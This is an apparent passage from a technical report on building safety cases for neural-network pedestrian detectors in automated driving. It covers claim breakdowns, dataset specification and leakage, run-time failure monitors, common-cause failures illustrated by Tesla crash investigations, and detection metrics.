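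A semantic approximation replaces the set of all possible camera images with a subset that covers the attributes people consider relevant, such as age, occlusion and weather. The condition-weighted miss rate that Salay and colleagues use can support the overall part of the performance claim. The slices serve as the separate limit for each condition, but they must include combinations of attributes as well as single ones. A detector may do well on children and on partly hidden adults, yet miss one partly hidden child in ten because the training data contained hardly any.

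The reasoning claim is the most unusual of the three, since requirements on conventional perception software rarely cover what happens between input and output. Engineers can support each of its sub-claims either by writing down a concept or rule in advance and checking it formally, or by extracting what the network has learned and having a person inspect it.

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, suggest examples of such rules: a head usually belongs to a pedestrian, pedestrians usually don't fly, and detection should not depend on the colour of clothing. The first two rules have exceptions. A network that always attributed a head to a pedestrian would produce a ghost detection from a head on a bus-stop poster, and one that ruled out pedestrians in mid-air might miss a worker on a lifting platform.

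Schwalbe and Schels rely on expert judgement to decide which concepts the network needs. For example, a network that reads speed limits must be able to tell digits apart. The necessary concepts are harder to identify for pedestrian detection. A detector may recognise a person under an umbrella from the outline of the legs, so a weak internal representation of "head" is a reason to look further rather than proof of a hazard.

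The main difficulty in the stability claim is deciding which perturbations are "relevant". They have to be realistic, and Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that identifying all the realistic ones remains a challenge. The boundary between the stability and performance claims is also unclear, because weather is one of their examples of an attribute and fog is one of their examples of noise. A team can put fog under either claim or both. This creates a gap only if the people working on each claim believe the others have dealt with fog.

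### Why one claim does not imply another

Suppose the developers recorded nearly all their test encounters at crossings with traffic lights and only 0.5% elsewhere. The network misses 1 in 5,000 pedestrians near a light and 1 in 10 of the others. Its measured miss rate is

0.995 × 0.0002 + 0.005 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0007

This is within the limit of 0.001. On roads where 5% of encounters happen away from traffic lights, the same network misses about 0.0052 of pedestrians, roughly five times the limit. Splitting the test results by weather, age and occlusion would not reveal the problem if encounters away from lights made up the same small share of every slice. Splitting them by distance from the nearest traffic light would, but somebody would first have to suspect that traffic lights affect the network's performance. The safety argument includes the reasoning claim to cover slices that nobody thought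 to test.

Correct reasoning does not guarantee stability either. A network could represent heads and legs and combine them sensibly in every image an expert inspects, but still fail to detect a pedestrian when sensor noise alters a few pixel values. This is because it computes "head" from those pixels.

Stability alone proves very little, because a network that never outputs a box is perfectly stable, and so is one that reliably places a box below every traffic light. But stability strengthens the other evidence. When a stable network passes a test, the result also supports a conclusion about similar images.

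### Five insufficiencies and the causes behind them

The three claims are only as good as the list of weaknesses they come from, and several groups have drawn up such lists. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) lists five insufficiencies: lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. The first three correspond roughly to simple generalisation, stability and opacity. The other two need more discussion.

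An implausible output might be a pedestrian of impossible size or in a physically impossible place. Sämann and colleagues also count wrong predictions with high scores as implausible. For the three-claim argument, a four-metre pedestrian is best treated as a symptom, because it may come from faulty reasoning or from a rare viewing angle that the training data did not cover, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

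Efficiency covers computing time and memory. Schwalbe and colleagues leave it out because it depends on the hardware and the implementation. For the pedestrian brake, however, a delay of 0.2 seconds at 50 km/h adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance, so the safety contract should include a limit on computing time even if the argument about the network's learned behaviour does not.

Sämann and colleagues also divide the causes of insufficiencies into inherited and acquired. They accept inherited causes, which follow from the basic principles of current AI technology, as given. Acquired causes come from the developers' choices of operational design domain, data, network design, training and post-processing. A project can change only the acquired causes, so this division helps a team decide what to do about a weakness it has found.

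### Safety concerns outside the network

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, go a step further back. They list nine "safety concerns", underlying issues that either cause a functional insufficiency or make safety hard to assess:

- data that do not approximate the real world well
- changes in the world over time
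- incomprehensible behaviour
- unknown behaviour in rare critical situations
- unreliable confidence information
- brittleness
- poor separation of test data from training data
- dependence on the quality of labels
- metrics that pay too little attention to safety

Several of these are not properties of the network. If pictures of the same street corner are in both the training data and the test data, removing them from the test data leaves the network's weights unchanged but may turn a pass into a fail. Labelling errors can do harm in both sets. If a labeller overlooks a child in a training image, the network may learn to ignore such children. If the same error occurs in a test image, the network is unaffected, but the test counts a correct detection as a false positive, or a miss as a correct result.

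The concern about metrics is also about how the network is measured. In an example from Willers and colleagues, a car with an emergency brake is travelling at 30 km/h when its network misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common metrics count this miss the same as one directly in front of the car, which makes the network look worse than it is. They can also make it look better when a test set consists mostly of large, fully visible pedestrians.

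Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, revised the list after discussions with engineers and safety experts. Their version has fourteen concerns in four categories.

| Category | Concerns | Specific to deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Limits on specifying the operational design domain; insufficient coverage of it; changes over time | No |
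| Data and data set preparation | Leakage between data sets; poor labels; bias; mismatch between the data and the domain of use | Yes |
| Network characteristics | Side effects of choices in building the model; difficulty of quantifying uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility | Yes |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation; evaluation that ignores safety; unknown predictions in rare cases | No |

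Only four of the fourteen concerns fall under the network's characteristics, and one of those, the side effects of model-building choices, is really about the developers' process. For example, training minimises a quantity called the loss, and a standard classification loss penalises mistaking a person for road no more heavily than mistaking a bus for a truck. If developers change the loss to penalise the dangerous mistake more, they have to justify the change and check that it has not made something else worse.

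The categories help a project assign the work. A data engineer can deal with leakage, but someone has to watch the roads after the car is on sale to notice changes in the world, such as the arrival of electric scooters. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the KI Absicherung project used the original list of concerns to structure its safety argument, and the concept inspired work on ISO/PAS 8800.

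The breakdown starts from the sources of failure because the same missing bounding box can have different causes, and each may need a different remedy. If the network misses the man at dusk because the training data contain few dark coats, more recordings may help. If it detects him only in every other image, the problem is brittleness, and adding many more pictures of dark coats may not help.

The concerns work better as a checklist for evidence than as the top level of an argument. A claim such as "label quality is sufficient" does not directly show that a pedestrian is safe. It matters when it supports a test result under the performance claim, because poor labels would invalidate that result. A reviewer can check leakage, labels, coverage and metrics for every such result.

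### AMLAS and the development lifecycle

A team can also divide the argument by stages of development. The best-known method of this kind is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes its six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Every stage ends with an argument pattern, a reusable GSN structure with blanks that the project fills in.

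The top claim in AMLAS is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. This claim explicitly assumes that the safety work on the whole system has set those requirements correctly, so AMLAS begins after the error budget has been derived. It requires 34 separate items of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes a 2022 safety case that uses AMLAS and the SOTIF process for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency brake.

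The 2021 guidance illustrates the step from system to network with pedestrians at a crossing. From 50 metres away, the component must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. For the network, this becomes a requirement that no box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. This relative limit avoids the problem with a fixed error in pixels, because 10% of a person 180 cm tall is 18 cm at any distance. But it applies only to boxes the network produces, so a separate requirement has to limit missed pedestrians.

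*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector. The detector must detect a sign on the planned path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of images. At 20 images a second, the last limit would still allow up to 720 false stop signs an hour, so here too the software behind the detector has to wait for several detections.

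They then combine the three requirements into one: a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. Paterson and colleagues point out that the project must show that meeting the threshold satisfies all three requirements. That is difficult because very different mixtures of errors can produce the same score. Average precision also summarises performance over a range of score thresholds, whereas the car uses only one.

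Under AMLAS, a team should set requirements for at least performance and robustness. In the stop-sign example, the detector must reach the same 0.90 across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscuration and three of damage to the sign. Testing every combination would take 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 slices. Most of this robustness requirement would fall under the performance claim of Schwalbe and colleagues, since their stability claim covers only slight perturbations. The AMLAS minimum doesn't include a counterpart to their reasoning claim, but a team could add one.

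AMLAS is better for organising a project and for showing an auditor that each step of development produced evidence. Its list of stages has a definite end, unlike a list of weaknesses. However, a team could complete all six stages without discovering that its detector relies on traffic lights, unless one of its requirements led to the discovery. The two breakdowns work well together if the team uses the performance, reasoning and stability claims to write the requirements in AMLAS's second stage.

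### Following a failure from cause to effect

Burton instead arranges the argument along a causal chain. It starts with a cause, such as training data with few people in dark clothing at dusk. The next three links, familiar from ISO 21448, are an insufficiency, a triggering condition and a wrong output, which Burton calls an error. The chain ends in a failure if the software that uses the network's output does not compensate for the error and the car does not brake.

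Engineers can take measures during design to remove the causes of an insufficiency or reduce it, and measures during operation to prevent an error from becoming a failure. The analysis also includes factors that weaken these measures. Opacity is one, because a plausibility check is harder to build for a network whose behaviour nobody understands.

Engineers can follow the chain forwards, taking each type of insufficiency and asking what causes it and what it could lead to, much as they do in failure mode and effects analysis of mechanical parts. They can also work backwards from a test failure to find its cause. This breakdown is the most useful one for investigating a particular miss or choosing between two remedies. It is less suitable for presenting a whole safety case, because a detector with dozens of potential insufficiencies would need dozens of chains, many with the same causes.

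### Separating the numerical target from reasonable effort

Another approach divides the argument by the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. One branch supports the claim that the network meets its numerical target with a stated level of confidence. The other supports the claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

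The result of a final test on untouched data supports the numerical target, while measures that improve the network, such as collecting more recordings or trying another design, support the ALARP branch. Separating the two shows when an argument satisfies only one of them. A team may have done everything reasonable and still have a network that misses one pedestrian in 200, five times the limit. Another team may meet the limit while ignoring an easy change to the training data that would halve the misses at dusk.

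This division is most helpful when a release board or an authority asks why the evidence is enough. It does little to help find weaknesses, so the ALARP branch still needs the three claims or a list of concerns underneath it.

### Can a list of weaknesses be complete?

The main objection to the breakdown by Schwalbe and colleagues is that nobody can show it covers every way a network can fail. If the safety case depends on the team having dealt with each weakness on the list, a single missing weakness breaks the argument.

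The history of the lists supports the objection. Sämann and colleagues claimed in 2020 that their five categories were comprehensive. The nine concerns that Willers and colleagues published that year became fourteen in 2024. Six concerns stayed the same, six came from splitting or extending three old ones, and only two were new, so most of the growth was refinement. The lists may be converging, but their agreement is weaker evidence of this than agreement among independent groups would be, because the people who wrote them overlap. Sämann also co-wrote the paper with the three claims, and Shervin Raafatnia co-wrote that paper and both lists of concerns.

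One reply is that ISO 21448 does not require a complete list. As Abrecht and colleagues explain, the standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in the field for new risks. This puts networks in the same position as any other part of an automated vehicle. Somebody still has to estimate the remaining risk, which is difficult, but compiling a complete list would be impossible.

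A representative test helps with that estimate because it counts misses whatever their cause. If the network finds the pedestrian in 3,000 representative encounters without a miss, the team can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, even if its list of weaknesses is poor. The test would probably not reveal a weakness that affects only one encounter in 100,000, but such a weakness can add at most 10⁻⁵ to the miss rate, or 1% of the limit. Rare weaknesses are dangerous mainly in large numbers, since a hundred of this size could use up the whole limit. A test without misses also limits their combined effect, provided that the sample is representative, which brings back the difficulty that Burton describes.

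Some lists avoid the objection by using categories that cover every case. Every weakness must appear in the network's response to its input, its inner workings, its output or its use of hardware, and every development activity belongs to some stage of the lifecycle. The set of headings is therefore complete, but the entries under a heading can still be incomplete. For example, a company can list "robustness" before anyone there has thought of insects on the lens.

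The most practical way to check the list for gaps is to trace every miss from testing back to its cause, as in Burton's backward analysis, and assign it to the performance, reasoning or stability claim. If some misses fit none of these claims, the list is incomplete. If 200 misses all fit, the list is probably adequate for the kinds of failure that tests of this type can find. The safety case should then claim no more than that, and cover other kinds of failure in the estimate of the remaining risk.

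### Where the thresholds come from

A claim that the network should be stable or reason correctly also does not specify how stable it must be or how correctly it must reason. Schwalbe and colleagues leave the question of how much each method reduces risk to future work, so a team cannot take thresholds from their paper.

The error budget already sets a threshold for the performance claim. It can also set one for natural perturbations if the team knows how often they occur. Suppose the lens is dirty in 1% of encounters and the team reserves a tenth of the limit, or 10⁻⁴, for misses with a dirty lens. The network may then miss at most 1 in 100 pedestrians when the lens is dirty, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. This calculation does not work for changes that a researcher constructs to be as harmful as possible, because they have no natural frequency on the road.

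The reasoning claim has no comparable conversion, since nobody can calculate how many pedestrians a network will miss because it represents heads poorly. A fixed threshold would therefore be arbitrary, and it is better to follow the ALARP branch and continue while reasonable effort still brings a clear improvement. For example, retraining might reduce the share of detections that depend on a nearby traffic light from 8% to 2%, and a second round might reduce it only to 1.8%. The team could defend stopping after the second round if the network also meets its numerical target. But progress may have slowed only because the team tried the same remedy twice, so the safety case should record which other remedies the team considered and how much effort they would have taken.

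## Evidence from design, data, training and run-time safeguards

A team can support the performance, reasoning and stability claims with test results, with evidence that it built the network in a way that prevents errors, and with evidence that other parts of the car catch some of the errors that remain. Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a safety case should draw on all three, because testing cannot cover every situation a car might encounter and carmakers have too little experience with networks in traffic to rely on good development practice alone.

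*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) sets three conditions for a method that produces evidence. The method must in principle measure what the claim requires, people must know that it works, and the team must have applied it correctly. Development records are good evidence of correct application, but they are weaker on the other two conditions because it is hard to say how many missed pedestrians a particular labelling guideline prevents.

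### Documents from design, data collection and training

Schwalbe and colleagues divide the creation of a network into design, data collection and training. Design produces an untrained network with initial weights, data collection produces labelled data sets, and training produces the finished network. In each phase, the developers first write down the requirements and later check whether the product meets them.

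| Document | Weakness it addresses | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Network specification and design guidelines | Too little image detail, instability, unusable scores | That training will produce the intended behaviour |
| Dataset specification | Poor generalisation to rare people and conditions | That the list of attributes is complete |
| Data acquisition strategy | Bias from where and when people recorded the data | That the roads will stay as they were |
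| Partitioning guidelines | Test results inflated by leakage | That the test data represent the road |
| Labelling specification and guidelines | Errors learned from wrong labels, misleading test results | That an assumption shared by all labellers is right |
| Training specification and strategy | Memorised images, learning too little, faulty reasoning | Which features the network has learned |
| Tuning guidelines | Arbitrary settings | That no other setting would be safer |
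| Configuration management strategy | Doubt about which network the evidence describes | That this network is good enough |

The network specification covers the type of network, its layers, input resolution, form of output and initial weights. Designers can derive some of these from the safety contract. The contract includes people as small as 50 cm at distances up to 50 metres, and with a focal length of 1,000 pixels such a person is 10 pixels high. Halving the resolution to save computing time would leave 5 pixels, and no training can restore the lost detail. A reviewer can check the resolution this way before any images are recorded.

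A good design does not determine what the network will learn. Abrecht and colleagues point out that two networks can perform equally well by the measure used in training and still have completely different weaknesses. Evidence from the design phase can therefore rule out some bad networks but cannot show that the trained network is good.

### Specifying pedestrians and scenes

ISO/PAS 8800 organises the work on a data set much like the work on software, from requirements through design and implementation to verification, validation and maintenance. It also lists properties a data set should have, including completeness, independence, representativeness and traceability. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of incomplete data: a set with only a few images of nearby obstacles, and a set without night images for a function that drivers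 will use at night.

To check completeness, the team needs a list of attributes with measurable limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive one for a car that parks itself and brakes when its detector finds an obstacle. They start from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian and work backwards through a fault tree (a diagram of the events that can combine to cause a hazard) to conditions such as light, rain, fog and speed. They then give each condition a unit and limits, so people who disagree about whether a recording shows dusk can settle it with a light meter. Twilight runs from 0.0011 to 10.8 lux, moderate rain from 0.25 to 0.77 cm per hour, and the densest of five grades of fog means visibility below 60 metres.

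They also refine the limits automatically, using rules learned from simulation runs. For driving above 57 km/h in very heavy rain, one rule places the car inside its operational design domain when visibility is below 2,615 metres and outside it when visibility is better, which looks like the wrong way round. An engineer should review any limit derived from data this way.

For the pedestrian brake, the list must describe people as well as scenes. A small illustrative version might look like this:

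| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Daylight, very dark day, twilight, night |
| Rain | None, light, moderate, heavy |
| Posture | Upright, crouching, lying, in a wheelchair |
| Share of the person hidden | Under 10%, 10 to 50%, over 50% |
| Place | Crossing with traffic lights, other crossing, elsewhere |
| Age | Child, adult |
| Clothing | Light, dark |

As with slices, checking one attribute at a time is not enough. Even checking every pair of values can miss the man who steps out from behind the van. The data may include people in dark coats at twilight, half-hidden people at twilight and half-hidden people in dark coats by day, but no half-hidden person in a dark coat at twilight.

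The seven attributes allow 2,304 complete combinations, which is too many to cover with real recordings. Their values also form 205 pairs and 1,048 triples. Covering the triples is a reasonable compromise because one encounter covers 35 of them, but it still takes a lot of data. Light, rain and posture alone form 64 triples, and each encounter covers only one of these. If the specification requires 50 encounters for each, the team needs at least 3,200. It will need far more if it collects them in ordinary traffic, where wheelchair users in heavy rain at night are very rare.

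The team can stage such scenes on a test track or generate synthetic images, but it must then show that a network that handles these also handles real scenes. It can also leave out a combination and give the reason. It should always count distinct people and encounters rather than images, because 50 images of one wheelchair user show very little about how the network handles another.

Full coverage only shows that the data include everything on the list, so developers should add to the list whenever a test failure reveals a new cause. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* notes that ISO/PAS 8800 emphasizes two-way links between each safety requirement and its data requirements. If the wheelchair recordings are later deleted for privacy reasons, developers can use these links to find which requirement has lost its support.

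### Near-identical frames in training and test data

Suppose the camera records 60 images of a three-second encounter. The team pools the images from all encounters and randomly assigns 80% to training and 20% to testing. A test image from the middle of a recording has two neighbours, taken a twentieth of a second before and after it. The probability that both are also in the test data is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. For the other 96% of these test images, the network has trained on an almost identical picture of the same man, coat and van.

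If the same man appears in both the training and test data, a network can pass the test by memorizing him, so the result is weak evidence of how it will handle a stranger. ISO/PAS 8800 lists independence between the two datasets to prevent this. Abbaspour and colleagues name splitting consecutive video frames between training and test data as a common violation. Another is taking all the data from the same streets, in the same weather and traffic.

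The remedy is to divide the data by whole recordings, and preferably by place. In Cityscapes, a public set of street images, all images from a given city are in the same part of the data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of two other well-known driving data sets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test recordings often cover the same locations. When the researchers separated the locations, systems that draw road maps from sensor data scored significantly lower, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best became doubtful.

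A team can also search for leaks with a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for images that look alike. This finds near-copies but probably not the same man filmed from across the street, so the team still has to divide the data by recording. Abbaspour and colleagues also recommend stratified random sampling, which keeps attributes such as weather in the same proportion in each part. The team has to sample whole recordings, because sampling single video frames would create the leak they warn about.

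Information about the test data can leak into development even if the training and test sets share no images. If the developers test 40 versions of the network on the same test data and keep the best, its score is probably too high because they used those data to choose it. Abrecht and colleagues recommend a hold-out set that the developers never receive. The partitioning guidelines should state who keeps this set, and the safety case should record each use of it.

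### Labels and training records

The labelling specification states, for example, whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian and how closely a box must fit. The guidelines help labellers label consistently. Software now does part of the labelling. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images, reduces manual effort by 33 to 36% with almost the same accuracy as manual labelling.

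Shared mistakes matter more here than average accuracy. If the labelling software and the detector both miss someone in a dark coat at dusk, the test records no error. It is therefore worth having people label a random sample without first seeing the software's boxes.

The training specification sets goals such as accuracy, robustness and well-calibrated scores, and it can include constraints on the network's internal logic. The training strategy describes the sequence of steps and how the team adjusts them. For example, the team might show the network wheelchair users more often than they occur in traffic, to reflect the severity of missing one. Training measures can have side effects. Abrecht and colleagues mention that training on deliberately disturbed images may reduce performance on normal ones or make the network less robust to other kinds of disturbance.

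Evidence for a training measure should compare networks trained with and without it on every slice of the test data, not just the slice it was meant to help. The team should repeat the comparison with several random starting points, because results differ between runs of the same training. If the share of wheelchair users the network misses falls from 4% to 3% but repeated runs vary by 2 percentage points, the team hasn't shown that the measure works.

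Configuration management links the other evidence to a specific network. The team records the code, data version, settings, random seed and weights for each training run. These records let the team return to an earlier stage if training goes wrong, and prove that the network in the car is the one they tested. Any later compression or retraining produces a different network, so the team has to re-establish the evidence for it.

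### How a safeguard lowers the safety load

Evidence from design, data and training supports the claim that the network makes few errors. A run-time safeguard reduces the harm from the network's remaining errors while the car is driving. Engineers say this lowers the safety load on the network, meaning the part of the risk reduction that depends on the network alone.

Suppose the network together with a monitor may miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The monitor notices 90% of the network's misses, and the car then reacts safely in 95% of those cases:

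share of misses made harmless = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

permitted miss rate of the network = 0.001 ÷ (1 − 0.855) ≈ 0.0069

The network is now allowed to miss almost 7 in 1,000, but the team has to justify two new figures. The 90% must hold for this network's misses under the conditions in which they occur. The 95% depends on what the car does after an alarm and how much time is left. The team also has to measure how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. This requires separate data for training the monitor, setting its threshold and testing it, with the same care to avoid leakage as for the network.

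### On the input: out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an image differs strongly from the training data. The idea is that a network is less reliable on unfamiliar images, so the car should be more careful with them. ODIN, an early method from 2017, softened the network's scores and made small changes to the image, because familiar and unfamiliar images respond differently to this treatment. Schwalbe and colleagues used ODIN as an example in 2020, and researchers have since proposed many successors.

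*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems (2025)* describes such detection as only one part of monitoring, which must also cover the sensor data, the context, the data flow, the network and its outputs. For example, if a frozen camera keeps delivering the same picture of an empty street, an out-of-distribution detector can miss the fault because each image resembles the training data.

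A more serious difficulty is that an image being unfamiliar is not the same as the detector missing a pedestrian in it. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured the difference in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, using YOLOv8, a common camera detector, on 2,693 test photographs containing 10,777 people. The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes not limited to traffic. A photograph counted as unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. Each monitor rejected photographs it classified as unsafe, with its threshold set to wrongly reject 5% of the safe ones. The researchers then measured how many of the people in the remaining photographs the detector had found.

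| Monitor | People found in accepted photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Three out-of-distribution methods | 65.1 to 65.5% |
| Classifier using a general-purpose vision network | 69.1% |
| Their own monitor, KGFP | 84.5% |

The out-of-distribution methods were almost useless on these photographs, because most of the detector's misses occurred in ordinary scenes. KGFP learned from labelled examples of the detector's successes and failures. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, and rejects the photograph if the two do not match. Most of its advantage seems to come from the labelled failures and from having both sets of features, since a plain classifier with the same information reached 83.7%.

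KGFP did less well on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, it raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Over six types of unfamiliar image, mostly artwork such as cartoons and sketches, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new domains too, but its results contradict this.

A manufacturer would need more information before relying on these percentages. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of all photographs KGFP rejected. The detector may look better only because the monitor removed crowded scenes, which a car still has to handle on the road. They also trained the monitor on the detector's own training photographs, where the detector's mistakes may differ from those it makes on new images. They do not report how long the monitor takes to run, although it needs a second large network.

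### In the network: uncertainty estimates

Other safeguards use signals from the network itself, the simplest being the score on each box. A score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct. Abrecht and colleagues note that networks are typically poorly calibrated without a separate correction, and that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data, where it is most needed.

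A network's uncertainty can come from the data or from the model. A distant figure in heavy rain may be impossible for anyone to identify, and a network can learn to report this data uncertainty. Model uncertainty, which comes from a lack of suitable training, takes more effort to estimate. In one method, the computer runs the network several times with different parts randomly switched off and compares the outputs. If they vary widely, the network's answer is unreliable.

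Scores have a more basic limitation for the pedestrian brake, because the network may produce no box, and therefore no score, when it overlooks the man at dusk. A monitor for missed people has to check something other than scores.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor that uses signals from inside a lidar detector called CenterPoint. The monitor summarises these signals with a few statistics, such as the mean and maximum, and tracks them over four frames, or 1.5 seconds. They trained it on 560 scenes from nuScenes and tested it on 150 others. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side. This happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or 15.25%.

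The study uses the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, to measure how well a monitor separates good frames from bad ones. The monitor reached 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one frame. A monitor based on the detector's highest score reached 0.436, worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think that frames with errors contain more objects, so at least one object is likely to get a high score.

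Their results also show what it costs to catch more errors. The numbers of frames below are calculated from the published rates.

| Errors caught | False-alarm rate on good frames | Errors caught (frames) | False alarms (frames) | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

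To catch 95% of the errors, the monitor raises an alarm in 79% of all frames. Only 18% of those alarms are correct, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm in every frame. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as an additional signal that requires little computation, not as a standalone safeguard. Its final stage takes only 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so it may be worth including even if it contributes little.

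The camera result for KGFP is an area of 0.929. It is not comparable with the previous figure, though it looks much better, because the sensors, scenes and definitions of a miss all differ. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a detection rate from one study and use it in the error budget of another detector.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine uncertainty about the data and the neural network with measurements of the surroundings, such as light and fog. A network of linked probabilities then estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and gives the uncertainty of that estimate. This could help if the detector is overconfident in fog. They demonstrate the method on the parking system but do not measure how many missed pedestrians it would catch.

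### On the output: plausibility, ensembles and fusion

A plausibility check compares the network's output with what can happen in the world. Schwalbe and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian cannot vanish in clear sight. If the network detects a pedestrian in five images and misses them in the sixth, the software can keep the bounding box for a few more images. The safety argument then depends less on the stability claim, because brief gaps no longer matter. The check does not help if the network never detects the pedestrian, and it makes ghost detections last longer. The team should use recorded sequences to count how many gaps the check bridges and how many ghost detections it prolongs.

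An ensemble runs several networks on the same image and combines their answers. It can correct errors that only one of them makes, but Schwalbe and colleagues warn that it may be hard to make the networks different enough. Networks with different designs still share a gap if they were all trained on recordings without wheelchair users. Fusion with radar or lidar is more promising. As in the error budget, the safety argument needs evidence of the second sensor's miss rate on pedestrians the network has missed.

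### When a monitor rejects correct detections

The simplest response to an uncertain detection is to discard it. This can reduce ghost detections, but it can be dangerous in a pedestrian braking system because it cannot prevent any misses and may add some. Suppose the network finds 999 of 1,000 pedestrians, and a monitor wrongly discards 2% of these correct detections for the whole encounter. The car then misses about 20 more people, raising the total from 1 to about 21 in 1,000.

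An alarm about a possible miss should instead make the car more cautious. It could slow down gently, get the brakes ready, accept boxes with lower scores or give more weight to the radar. Each of these has a drawback when the alarm is false. At 20 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 3,600 false alarms an hour, or one every second on average. A driver whose car keeps slowing down for no reason will probably switch the function off and lose its protection.

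The software can wait for several alarms in a row, but at 50 km/h, with the man 25 metres ahead, the car has about one second before it can no longer stop. Warning the driver then will usually be too late, so it is better to warn about the glare or fog before anyone steps into the road.

Stopping is not automatically a safe reaction either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary, so the reports do not establish whether a safeguard had stopped them. Even so, the crashes show that a safety case has to examine the reaction as carefully as the alarm, including what the vehicle behind will do.

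### When channels fail together

Suppose three camera networks each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car fails to brake only if all three miss the same person. If the networks fail independently, this happens once in a billion encounters. But if a tenth of each network's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as glare, they fail together in at least 1 encounter in 10,000, which is 100,000 times as often. The two extra networks then reduce the miss rate only by a factor of ten, and a fourth would make almost no further difference unless it still worked in glare.

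The same applies to a monitor that depends on the same camera as the detector. Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the US road-safety regulator's preliminary evaluation of nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

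According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded its investigation in March 2026, and its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that it was still collecting information in July. Whatever the outcome, separate tests of the detector and the monitor would not have shown how often both fail in the same scene. To measure this, a team has to run the network, the monitor and any second sensor on the same recorded encounters, including those with glare and fog, and count the joint failures.

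## Evidence from testing and inspecting the trained network

Even with good training records and a working monitor, engineers still need to find out how often the finished network misses people. They can test it on new recordings to support the performance claim, inspect its internal workings to support the reasoning claim, and alter its input images to support the stability claim. Only the tests on new recordings produce a figure they can compare directly with the error budget's limit of one missed pedestrian in 1,000 encounters.

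### When a box counts as a detection

Testers usually decide whether the network's box matches a labelled person by computing intersection over union (IoU), the area where the network's box and the labelled box overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Pedestrian benchmarks usually require an IoU above 0.5 for a match.

Suppose the labelled box is 50 cm wide and 180 cm tall. If the network's box is the same size but 20 cm too far left, the IoU is 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43. The test counts this as a miss, although the box meets the contract's 20 cm guarantee. If the box is instead 50 cm too high, the IoU is 130 ÷ 230 = 0.57. The test counts this as a detection, although the box violates the guarantee. The team should therefore test the 20 cm guarantee separately and explain its choice of overlap threshold in the test report.

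### Which misses matter

The standard metric for pedestrian detectors is the log-average miss rate. Testers adjust the confidence threshold to get nine levels of false detections, from 0.01 to 1 per image, and take the geometric mean of the nine miss rates. On Cityscapes, the usual comparison leaves out people who are less than 50 pixels tall or more than 35% hidden, and counts all other misses equally.

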